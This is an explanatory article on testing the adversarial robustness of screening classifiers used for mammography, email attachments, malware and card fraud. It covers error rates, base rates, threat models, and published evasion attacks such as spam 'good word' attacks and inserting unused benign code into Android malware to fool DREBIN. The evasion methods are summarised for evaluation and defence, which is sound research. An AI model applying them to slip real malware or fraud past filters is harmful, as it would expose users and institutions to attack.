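# Adversarial robustness of classifiers used in high-stakes screening

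## What does a screening classifier do, and how is it normally tested?

A screening classifier is a computer model that scores each incoming item and flags those above a threshold for blocking or closer inspection. Hospitals use these models to screen scans, email providers use them for attachments and banks use them for payments, because far more comes in than people could examine and nearly all of it is harmless. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a classifier still works when somebody chooses or alters the input to get a wrong answer. Robustness tests use the vocabulary and much of the method of the ordinary test, which measures how often a classifier errs on data that nobody has tampered with.

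### From input to action

Software first turns the item into features, which are numbers describing it. A model trained on past cases then combines the features into a score. Someone has already chosen a threshold and decided what happens to items that score above it.

In Germany's breast screening programme, radiographers take two X-ray images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites where the radiologists could choose to use a commercial system called Vara MG. Its neural networks extract features from the pixels, so nobody has to specify them by hand. The system scores each image, takes account of any earlier mammograms, and gives the whole examination a score from 0 (least suspicious)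 to 1 (most suspicious).

Vara MG does this with two models, each with its own threshold, which the developers set using older screening data. One model picks out about 60% of examinations as clearly unsuspicious, and the software tags these "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The other picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. For these examinations, the software shows an alert, with the suspicious region marked, only after the radiologist has read the images and found nothing. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert. Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations during the study. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those examinations proved to have cancer.

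Similar scores can lead to different actions. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, an AI model scored mammography examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*.

An email attachment goes through an extra stage because the mail service needs to know its file type, and a sender can give a file any name. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that Google built into Gmail to identify file types. The model reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file and outputs the most probable type. Security software uses the type to block banned files, such as programs sent as attachments, and to send the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, since such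 scanners are too resource-intensive to run on every file.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, shows what a malware scanner might measure. It represents each PDF as 696 numbers, including the file's size, its entropy (roughly, how random its bytes look), a count of each byte value and the presence of certain telltale strings. The classifier adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees to score the file, and a mail service could block any file that scored above its threshold.

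Card payments must be screened too quickly for a person to read each one. Radar, the fraud filter of the payments company Stripe, processes more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, as one of Stripe's engineers explains in *How we built it*. These include whether the cardholder's name fits the email address and how many cards have already been used from the same internet address. Radar gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to *Transaction risk prevention*, a page in Stripe's documentation, the company by default blocks payments that score 75 or more. It allows those that score 65 to 74 but labels them "elevated risk", and merchants on some plans can send them to a person for review.

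### Counting the errors

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. The *detection rate* is the share of truly harmful or diseased cases that the classifier flags. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags; doctors usually quote specificity, which is 100% minus that figure. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The *base rate* is the share of harmful cases among all the items that come in. (One trap for readers of the medical literature: the "breast cancer detection rate" of Eisemann and colleagues is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, which leaves out the cancers missed.)

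Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, compare fraud detectors on several public datasets, one of which holds 284,807 card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. Take 1,000,000 payments with that base rate, and a classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,530 | 170 | 1,700 |
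| Honest | 9,983 | 988,317 | 998,300 |
| Total | 11,513 | 988,487 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,530 of the 11,513 flagged payments are frauds, so precision is about 13%. Both error rates looked respectable. But there are 587 honest payments for every fraudulent one, and 1% of the honest ones is still almost six times the number of frauds. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

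precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, does not show this. The classifier in the table gets 989,847 payments right, or 99.0%. A program that never flags anything would get 998,300 right, or 99.8%, but would catch no fraud. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues judge fraud detectors by measures that involve precision.

Figures from working systems are similar. Stripe puts fraud at around 1 payment in 1,000 and reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that is about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongful blocks, so even if Radar caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent. Base rates also depend on how fraud is measured. The European Banking Authority (2025) puts fraud at about 0.002% of the total value of all kinds of payment in the European Economic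 Area in 2024. In the German mammography study, radiologists recalled 41.9 women in every 1,000 for further tests and found cancer in 6.2, a precision of 14.9% for people and software together. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a flag. A recalled woman faces an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy, while a customer whose payment fails may just try another card.

### All thresholds at once

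Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so a single pair of error rates describes a classifier at only one threshold. A *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has a ROC AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against the detection rate across the same thresholds, and the area under it is the PR AUC.

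The base rate strongly affects a precision-recall curve. For example, a classifier that scored items at random would have an area under that curve (PR AUC) about equal to the base rate. The base rate has no effect on a ROC curve, because one axis is calculated only from harmful items and the other only from harmless items.

The malware benchmark shows how much ROC AUC and PR AUC can differ. On their regular test files, half of them malicious, Joyce and colleagues got 0.997 on both measures. When they replaced the ordinary malware with 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, had initially missed, the ROC AUC was 0.954 and the PR AUC 0.572. The PR AUC fell partly because these files were harder to detect. The chance that a malicious file scores below a harmless one rose about fifteenfold. But malicious files also now made up about 2% of the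 total instead of 50%, which would have lowered the PR AUC even if they had been no harder to detect. A buyer who saw only the ROC AUC of 0.954 could easily think the filter was good, and one who compared only the PR AUCs would attribute the whole drop to harder files.

An operator has to pick one threshold, so a single point on the curve is often more useful than the area under it. On the regular test files, the classifier detected 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. With half the files malicious, precision is about 99%. If one attachment in 1,000 were malicious, the same rates would give a precision below 9%. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware tasks need a false positive rate under 0.1%.

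### The usual test

A model can do well on its training data by memorising them, so engineers keep some labelled data back. Fratantonio and colleagues split 26.5 million files at random. They trained the model on about 24 million, used 1.2 million to choose its settings and thresholds, and kept another 1.2 million only for the final measurement. Joyce and colleagues instead split their files by date, training on 52 weeks of files and testing on the following 12. This is closer to working conditions, where every file is newer than the training data.

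When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They then average the five results to estimate the classifier's performance.

Any such estimate comes from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI. Screening with AI support had a detection rate of 80.5% (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and a specificity of 98.5% (98.4% to 98.6%). The interval for the detection rate is wider because cancer is rare. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support missed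 82 cancers, which implies about 420 cancers in all. The detection rate is therefore based on about 420 women, while the specificity is based on more than 50,000 healthy women.

When the cases are rarer, a test set can contain very few of them. Zeng and colleagues draw a tenth of the 284,807 card payments and keep a fifth of that tenth for testing, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set. Each missed fraud therefore lowers the detection rate by about ten percentage points. Their neural network's PR AUC on this dataset averaged 0.683 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.189, so a comparison between two models tested this way means little.

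The tester also needs the right answers, and for missed cases these come late or never. The MASAI researchers waited two years to count the cancers that surfaced after a normal screening result. Joyce and colleagues used antivirus scans run at least 30 days after a file first appeared. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest. The test therefore omits the doubtful files, which are presumably the hardest for a filter to classify. Stripe cannot see whether a blocked payment was legitimate, because the payment never goes through. That may be why the company alters the reported score for a small subset of payments, which it says helps it measure false positive rate and recall.

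All of this testing assumes that inputs met in use follow the same distribution as the test data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli call this the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first appeared in 2014). A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling from that distribution, so it doesn't show how the classifier will perform when someone deliberately chooses the inputs.

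### Who supplies the input

How much that matters depends on who supplies the input and what they want. A mammogram comes from a patient, who has every reason to want the right answer, though other people also handle the images. Most people who send email attachments are harmless, but someone sending malware gains directly when the filter misses it, as does someone paying with a stolen card when the fraud filter lets the payment through. However, a fraudster controls only part of the input. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a fraudster may influence the details of the transaction but cannot freely rewrite an account's history or the platform's internal risk scores.

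An attacker can target a classifier at two stages. *Poisoning* happens during training, when the attacker adds or modifies some of the training data. *Evasion* happens during use, when the attacker changes an input to get the answer they want from the trained classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this distinction in its taxonomy; Biggio and colleagues use the older terms "causative" for attacks that interfere with learning and "exploratory" for attacks that don't. An attacker could, at least in principle, use either method against Radar. It learns from merchants' reports of fraud, so false reports would be poisoning, while a fraudster who disguises a purchase is attempting evasion. The subject here is evasion. Before they begin, testers have to state what the attacker knows and can change, because both vary so much from case to case.

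## Why does the normal test mislead when someone chooses the input?

The stationarity assumption, that inputs in use will resemble those in the test, has two parts, which Biggio and colleagues write in symbols. Let *Y* be an item's true class, legitimate or malicious, and let *X* be its features. Then *p*(*Y*) gives the base rate, and *p*(*X*|*Y*) is the distribution of features within a class (what malicious files look like, for example, and how common each kind is). Under the assumption, both are the same in the training data and in everything the classifier meets afterwards:

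p_train(Y) = p_test(Y)

p_train(X|Y) = p_test(X|Y)

An attacker can change either *p*(*Y*), the proportion of each class, or *p*(*X*|*Y*), the distribution of inputs within a class. A spammer who sends twice as many emails changes *p*(*Y*), and with it the filter's precision, but the detection rate and false positive rate stay the same. If the spammer rewrites the emails instead, *p*(*X*|*Y*) for spam changes, and so does the detection rate. An engineer cannot work out the new rate from the old test data because they contain none of the rewritten emails.

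The normal test assumes that nobody picks inputs to make the model fail, and in many applications nobody has a reason to. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives machine translation as a case where it is valid to assume this. The assumption fails in intrusion detection and high-frequency trading, because people there look for inputs that the model will get wrong. Papernot compares this to Goodhart's law, the economic principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

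### New inputs and repeated ones

Statisticians call data "independent and identically distributed" when each item comes from the same distribution and no item affects which others turn up. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker can violate both conditions. An attacker can send unusual inputs, such as a stop sign altered to confuse a vision model, so that the inputs are no longer identically distributed. An attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can also send it repeatedly, which makes the inputs no longer independent.

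An attacker can lower a filter's detection rate without knowing how to alter a file. Suppose a filter catches 99% of ordinary malware. An attacker tries different malicious files until one gets through, then sends that file 1,000 times, while 1,000 ordinary malicious files arrive from elsewhere. The filter catches 990 of the ordinary files and none of the copies, so its detection rate is 990 out of 2,000, or 49.5%.

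A better filter would hardly help once the attacker had found a mistake. One that caught 99.9% of ordinary malware would catch 999 of the 2,000 files, or 49.95%. But the attacker would need about 1,000 tries on average to find a file that got through, instead of about 100. The defender can also block exact copies as soon as somebody recognises the first one, so the damage depends on how quickly that happens, and tests on held-back data don't measure that speed.

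### Choosing between two models

Biggio and colleagues treat the items in a class as a mixture of those an attacker has manipulated and those nobody has touched. They keep the stationarity assumption for the untouched ones. Let *q* be the share of harmful items that an attacker has crafted, *T* the detection rate on ordinary harmful items and *R* the detection rate on crafted ones. Then:

detection rate = (1 − *q*)*T* + *qR*

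The usual test measures only *T*, which is enough when *q* is zero. In the repeated-file example, *q* is 50% and *R* is zero.

Goodfellow recommends choosing the model that does best at the expected proportion of attacks. For example, two models might have the same false positive rate, but model A detects 95% of ordinary harmful items and only 10% of crafted ones, while model B detects 90% and 60%.

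| Crafted share of harmful items (*q*) | Model A detects | Model B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| 9.1% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 75.0% |

A buyer who saw only the ordinary test would pick model A. The models draw level when:

*q* = (*T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub>) / [(*T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub>) + (*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)]

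Here the threshold is 5/(5 + 50), or about 9% of the harmful items, and model B is better above it. In a million card payments with 1,700 frauds, that is about 155 payments.

Goodfellow examines a similar choice between models that recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A defence called adversarial logit pairing (ALP) made a model more accurate on manipulated images but less accurate on clean ones. The ALP model became the better choice once attackers had manipulated about 7.1% of the images. A third model was more accurate than the ALP model on clean images, but it was not the best of the three at any proportion of manipulated images.

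Neither *R* nor *q* is easy to pin down. Goodfellow warns that a measured *R* is usually an upper bound, because the tester has tried one particular attack and a cleverer one might do more damage. ALP itself soon became an example. Its developers had reported that the model still classified 27.9% of images correctly under attack. A month after Goodfellow's article, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, got 0.6%. They kept the same limit on how far the attacker could change each pixel, but the attack improves an image in small steps, and they let it run for up to 1,000 steps where the developers' code stopped at 20 by default. (They tested the models that the developers had released. The developers replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.)

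An error of that kind can change which model is the better choice. If a stronger attack cut model B's *R* from 60% to 12% and left model A's at 10%, the break-even share would rise from 9% to 71%.

Goodfellow assumes that *q* is the same for every model, though he notes that attackers may target the more vulnerable ones. At a *q* of 5%, model A looks slightly better. But if attackers responded to its weakness by sending twice as many crafted items, it would detect 86.5% of harmful items, less than the 88.5% that model B detects at the original 5%. Biggio and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict how many attacks a classifier will face, or of what kind. They recommend simulating attacks before deployment and checking how the classifier performs under each.

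### What spam filters taught

Much of this thinking began with email. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch those tricks, and the spammers found new ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a formal game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. Each alteration has a drawback for the adversary, such as making an advertisement less effective, and the adversary makes the changes only if the benefit of getting through outweighs the drawbacks.

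One experiment simulated a spammer trying to evade a filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. The filter was a naive Bayes model, which scores each word separately and adds up the scores. It caught 387 of the 481 spam messages, about 80%, when they were unaltered. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it caught none. The filter wrongly blocked two legitimate messages in both tests, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked mail would not have noticed the failure.

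Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allowed for the spammer's best move. It missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail, a strong recovery, but the conditions were favorable. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the original filter perfectly but did not expect it to change. When the researchers let the two sides keep playing, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The filter came to treat words the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then treated them as harmless again.

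*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave the attacker less knowledge, and their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, calls the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. "Good words" are words that a filter associates with legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. The maximum entropy filter learns its word weights jointly instead of one at a time. With both set to a false positive rate of 10%, it missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

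Lowd and Meek added up to 100 good words to each spam message, using lists that an attacker could compile by sending test messages to the filter. With the kind of list that took fewer test messages to compile, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before. The maximum entropy filter, which had won the ordinary test, blocked 99.8% less. It gave some words very large weights, so a few good ones could outweigh everything suspicious in a message.

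The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how few messages spammers would have to doctor to reverse the ranking. Lowd and Meek don't report absolute detection rates, because the users' labels contained too many errors. If the naive Bayes filter caught 90% of ordinary spam, the other filter would have caught about 93%. Under attack, the naive Bayes filter would have caught about 34% and the other about 0.2%. On these figures, the naive Bayes filter would be the better choice once spammers had doctored about 8% of their messages.

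The ranking also depended on what the attacker could find out. To get half of the blocked spam through, an attacker with no access to the filter had to add 112 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages needed 29 and 9 respectively. A filter therefore has a separate *R* for each combination of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Retraining on the doctored messages brought both filters back to roughly their original performance. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against words from the same lists, and a real spammer would look for new ones. They "assume (and hope!)" that engineers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

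Biggio and colleagues later found the same problem in eight spam filters that performed about equally well on the ordinary test, which uses untouched messages. They trained the filters on one public collection of email, using two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes. Under attack, every filter ended up missing all the spam after changes to between 30 and 50 words per message. Some failed much sooner than others, though, and a logistic regression model with a vocabulary of 20,000 words was clearly the best at every stage.

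Biggio and colleagues also simulated attacks on an identity check that combines a face match with a fingerprint match. Many people believed that such a system was safer because an impostor would have to fake both. When set to accept 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors in the ordinary test, which included only impostors who weren't trying to imitate anyone. It accepted about 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the user's face, and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Real copies are rarely perfect, and the researchers admit that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

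### Attacks, drift and accidents

Inputs also change when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. People start writing emails about new subjects (an example of *drift*), or a camera shakes and blurs the picture (natural corruption). In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition under which an input is an adversarial example if somebody designed it to make the model err, whatever its content. Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, offers his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, for which a leading vision model could suggest only the tag "material". Anyone might take such a picture by accident, but Goodfellow counts his as adversarial because he went out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model.

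The same corrupted image can occur by accident or be chosen by an attacker, but only the attacker selects it because the model misreads it. If a model misreads 1% of blurred images, a tester can estimate that rate by blurring images at random. An attacker who can choose the blur will use the one that works every time. Testing with random corruption therefore measures an average, but the operator needs to know how bad the worst case is and how easily somebody could find it.

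Attack also differs from drift because the attacker responds to the classifier, so spam changes partly because of the filter. Dalvi and colleagues observe that engineers already had learning methods that could follow a changing world, but that these methods did not allow the change to depend on the classifier. To imitate drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection of messages about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection, whereas 20 well-chosen words had let all the spam through. The collections were small, and drift over several years could do more damage, but an engineer who had tested only for drift would have concluded that the filter was sturdy.

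Drift and attacks also call for different tests. According to Biggio and colleagues, a test for drift should measure how quickly a classifier recovers after a change. A test for attacks is meant to find the serious ones before deployment.

Gilmer and colleagues add that much depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker settles on a method without regard to the defender's model, the crafted inputs have their own distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them, which is close to handling ordinary drift. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker can design inputs against the finished model, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Spam and malware alternate between these situations because each side keeps responding to the other. Malware also changes as software develops, so a falling detection rate doesn't by itself indicate an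 attack.

### How often researchers leave the attacker out

Spam researchers had described the problem by 2004, so later security research could have accounted for it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers that used machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware and network intrusions, all published within ten years at the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and looked for ten common errors, or "pitfalls". One is an "inappropriate threat model", meaning that the researchers did not consider attacks on the machine learning itself, such as evasion or poisoning.

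More than half of the papers had this pitfall at least in part, a count that includes papers whose authors had dealt with some of the problem. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers for their prominent use of machine learning, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field. On the other hand, the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and the papers had passed the strictest review in the discipline.

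Other errors were even more common. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem, at least in part. In 73%, the researchers trained with information they would not have had in practice. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls.

Errors like these can hide the fact that a test includes no attacker trying to evade detection. Arp and colleagues re-examined a well-known dataset in which a simulated infection spreads through a small Wi-Fi network. A complex detector made of neural networks caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while a simple rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%. The infection flooded the network with so much traffic that almost any detector would have caught it, so a high score on this dataset is little evidence that a detector would catch an intruder who tries to avoid notice.

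In another experiment, researchers trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It detected 96.4% of the malware. When they took both kinds from Google's store, it detected only 84.6%, although overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app in this experiment was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Nobody had attacked it, but a malware author could easily add that address to make an app look more harmless.

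Arp and colleagues asked 135 authors from the 30 papers for their views, and 49 replied. On average, they agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work. In the papers, though, the authors had discussed only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a later survey of security research on large language models, used a different list of nine pitfalls and put the share discussed at about 16%. All 72 papers in that survey had at least one pitfall, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of similar errors in research that applies reinforcement learning to security.

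## What must a stress test specify before it starts?

A tester begins by writing down a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim that a classifier is robust is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If a vendor promises only that a filter "resists manipulation", a critic can always find some drastic manipulation that beats it, and the vendor can always reply that the promise didn't cover it. But a critic can test a specific claim, such as that the filter still catches 90% of spam after a spammer adds up to 20 words to each message.

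### Goal, knowledge and capability

NIST sorts attackers' goals into three groups: making a system unavailable to its users, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information from it. Evasion belongs to the wrong-answer group, but the tester still has to specify which wrong answer. A malware author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless file sets off an alarm. An intruder at a door with face recognition needs more than a mistake. As Goodfellow notes, the system has to take the intruder for a particular person who has access. (The word "targeted" causes confusion here. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer, and Biggio and colleagues for one that concentrates on particular items, such as a single email.)

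Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters (such as the weight a filter gives each word) and any feedback the classifier provides. In a *white-box* test, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a *black-box* test, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or less, and *gray-box* covers everything between. Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" for very different amounts of access, so a tester should list what the attacker has. In Biggio and colleagues' simulations, a spammer knew every word weight and the filter's threshold, while an impostor knew only whose identity to claim and that the system checked a face and a fingerprint.

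A stress test must specify how much the attacker knows, and Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming complete knowledge of how the defence works. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

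NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the access that ordinary users have. An operator can't tell from a poor white-box result how much work a real attacker would face. Which of Lowd and Meek's two spam filters was more robust depended on whether the spammer could send test messages, so it is worth measuring both white-box and black-box robustness.

Capability covers what the attacker can alter. Biggio and colleagues ask whether the attacker can reach the training data or only the inputs, whether they can change the proportion of harmful items, how many items of each class they control, and which features they can change and by how much. The question about features includes the links between them, because changing one often requires changing another.

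### Three attackers

The table fills in a threat model for three imagined attackers. The entries are plausible assumptions that a tester would need to check against the real system.

| | Malware author | Loan applicant | Clinic billing an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A malicious file passes as harmless | The lender approves a loan it would otherwise refuse | The insurer pays an inflated claim without review |
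| Training data | Can collect similar files | Has almost none | Has its own past claims |
| Features | Can study published detectors | Knows the questions on the form, but not what the lender adds | Knows the billing codes, but not how the insurer compares clinics |
| Algorithm and parameters | May own a copy of the scanner | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feedback | Can scan a file many times in private | One decision per application | Payment or refusal on many claims |
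| Can change | Almost anything in the file | Stated income, loan purpose, amount requested | Codes, dates, notes, attached images |
| Limits | The file must still run and do its harm | Answers must survive checks against documents and credit records | Claims must agree with patient records if an auditor looks |
| Number of items | Thousands | One or a few | Many, though a pattern may attract an audit |

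A test that suits the malware author would be badly wrong for the loan applicant, who gets one attempt and cannot see a score. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of loans between private individuals, acknowledges that its attacks are "stylised approximations". They follow the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input move the score fastest) and do not fully account for which changes are feasible, what borrowers stand to gain or how lenders verify what borrowers tell them.

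The clinic's goal depends on what the insurer's classifier does. If the model flags suspicious claims, the clinic wants it to miss one. If the insurer uses a model to confirm that a scan shows the disease named on the bill, the clinic wants it to find disease in a healthy patient. The tester would then have to measure how much an attack raises the false positive rate, and the detection rate would be irrelevant.

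### Limiting the attacker by distance

Most research on adversarial examples concerns photographs, and it usually limits the attacker by distance. The tester takes an image *x*, which is a list of pixel values, and lets the attacker submit any image *x′* for which:

max<sub>*i*</sub> |*x′*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the attacker's budget. The permitted images form a *norm ball* around the original. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can move every pixel value up or down by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Alternatives include L0, which counts the values changed, and L2, which is straight-line distance. Changing one value by 100 steps would exceed the L∞ budget of 8/255 but count as only 1 under L0.

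Researchers adopted norm balls because a tester needs the correct label for every altered image, and paying people to label them all would be slow and expensive. If an altered image stays close enough to one whose label is known, the tester can reuse that label. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that the changes are supposed to be imperceptible. Ideally ε, the radius of the ball, would be as large as possible without changing what the image shows, so that the test covers more inputs.

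He illustrates the choice of L∞ with handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A 4 and a 9 in the collection were only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, but random noise that left a 4 recognisable moved it by 4.8. An L2 budget large enough to allow that noise would therefore also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9, making the reused label wrong. In L∞ distance, the noise moved the image by only 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits he shows were 0.76 apart. However, an L∞ budget of 0.5 would still let an attacker turn any picture solid grey.

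Goodfellow calls this arrangement a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but does not represent real security problems. Carlini and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, agree that it is highly limited, but add that a model that fails inside a norm ball will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. That is reasonable if an attacker can edit an image file pixel by pixel, but much less certain for a loan application or a program, where the feature values that fool the model may not correspond to anything an attacker could submit.

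Norm balls fit most screening tasks badly. Many malware detectors record only whether a program has each feature, as 1 or 0, so any change to a feature is the largest possible one and an L∞ budget is useless. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) instead counts how many features the attacker has switched, but a malware author has no particular reason to keep that number small as long as the program still works.

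The columns in a table of financial or medical data have different units and depend on each other. The amount, term and interest rate of a standard loan determine the monthly payment, so an attack that changes only the payment produces an impossible record. *CaFA* (2025), a method for attacking classifiers of tabular data, therefore constrains both the values in each column and the relations between columns. It also reports that the constraints in some earlier methods allowed impossible records, which distorted the estimate of robustness.

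Distance is also a poor guide to whether the label is still correct. Malware is still malware after its author adds a megabyte of harmless code, and an applicant who exaggerates their income is no more likely to repay, however large the lie. But an applicant who really pays off a debt may become a better risk, in which case approval is correct. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, makes a similar point about changes that raise an applicant's real risk. Rejection would then be correct, so the attack would not have exposed an error.

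### Inputs that could really exist

A *feasible input* is an altered input that could exist in the world and still serves the attacker's purpose. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to software in detail. It distinguishes the *problem space*, which contains real objects such as apps and PDFs, from the *feature space*, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier works with. A function φ turns an object *z* into its features, *x* = φ(*z*). Testers usually can't run φ backwards, so they may find a list of numbers that the model gets wrong but have no way to build an app that produces it.

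Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack to state four constraints. *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make to the object, such as adding code but not removing any. *Preserved semantics* means that the altered object still does what the attacker needs, which a tester can check by running the same tests on both versions. *Plausibility* means that a person inspecting the object would think it genuine. *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the alteration survives routine steps that involve no machine learning, such as compressing an image or stripping unused code from a program. In a later version of the work, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, replaced this last constraint with "absent artifacts", which roughly requires that the alteration leave no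 telltale traces.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. Suppose an attacker wants an app to contain one feature that is typical of harmless apps. The code for it may need other components to work, and the classifier may count those too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras *side-effect features*. If δ is the change the attacker wanted, **T** the sequence of alterations made to the app and η the side effects, then:

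φ(**T**(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

The side effects can make the app look more or less suspicious, and for software the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if there is also an attack in feature space that respects the constraints on features. So if a tester could prove that no such feature-space attack exists, the classifier would be safe from attacks on real objects too. Their second result is that finding a feature-space attack proves the classifier is vulnerable only under a further condition, for example that the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value without side effects. Someone editing a digital image can do this with pixels, which is why image researchers could mostly ignore the distinction between feature-space attacks and attacks on real objects.

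The researchers then tried to evade DREBIN, which classifies Android apps as harmless or malicious by checking for certain permissions, web addresses and other components. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly over the features so an attacker has to change more of them. The dataset had 152,632 harmless apps and 17,625 malicious ones from 2017 and 2018. They trained the classifiers on a random 66% of the apps and tested them on the rest, which included 5,952 malicious apps. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of these and Sec-SVM detected 4,108.

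The attack was white-box. A program added working code from harmless apps to each detected malicious app and made sure the new code would never run. Every app the program altered without an error evaded the classifier it was built to fool, whether DREBIN or Sec-SVM. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

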